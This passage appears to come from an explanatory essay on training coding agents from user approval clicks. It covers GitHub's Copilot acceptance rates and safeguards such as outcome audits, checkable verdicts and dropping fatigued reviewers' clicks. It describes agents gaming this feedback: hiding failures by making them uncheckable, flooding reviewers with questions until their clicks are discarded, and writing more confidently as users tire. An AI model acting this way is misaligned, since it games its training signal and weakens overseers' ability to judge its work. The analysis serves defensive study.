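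GitHub uses acceptance rates to choose between finished models. In its November release, the acceptance rate rose 26.5 percent while the number of suggestions shown fell 24.5 percent. Total acceptances therefore fell by about 4 percent, if the number of opportunities to show suggestions stayed the same. Choosing among finished models exploits flaws in the measure less than rewarding a model for every click, but GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates before that release, and the winner may have scored well partly because of such a flaw. For another Copilot model, GitHub's *The road to better completions* also reports how many accepted characters users kept, which can reveal suggestions that they accept and soon delete.

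### Safeguards and their costs

A company can store permission clicks as records of permission and later ask a sample of users whether the action helped. The company needs a separate log for the answers and the users' permission to train on them. The question also interrupts people, and those who reply may not be typical. For a coding agent, asking at the end of a task would probably be tolerable.

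**Outcome audits.** Mitchell and colleagues accept training on people's preferences only if someone checks approval signals against independent measures of oversight quality. Anthropic's grading of flagged sessions is one kind of outcome audit. A random sample would support broader conclusions but find few errors. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, auditors would have to examine 5,000 to find about five. They can sample risky commands more heavily and reweight the results to correct for it. They can also run some refused commands on an isolated copy of the project to see what would have happened, but this doesn't work for commands whose effects depend on the outside world.

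**Checkable verdicts.** The developer can judge a visible change to her checkout page, but not a prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py`. Training only on verdicts she could check removes many bad labels, but it also leaves the model with no feedback on some of the most dangerous actions. If uncheckable actions never count against an agent, training may teach it to make its failures uncheckable, as with Composer's broken calls. The company should therefore send a sample of these actions to auditors instead of discarding them all.

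**Excluding tired reviewers.** If f stays at 0.03, the fall in h from 0.17 to 0.05 during the testers' sessions raises the variance factor from 51 to 2,500. A late click then carries about a fiftieth as much information as an early one, so a company loses little by dropping it. It should drop late refusals along with late approvals, or commands that usually come late will look worse than they are. The model will still learn less about work that comes at the end of a job, such as releasing the finished code. An agent could also avoid bad labels by asking so many questions that its reviewer passes the limit after which clicks are dropped.

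Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. This could give early warning of the feedback loop, but they haven't tested it, and it requires monitoring the user as well as the agent. The writing could also change for a harmless reason, such as tired users asking for shorter answers.
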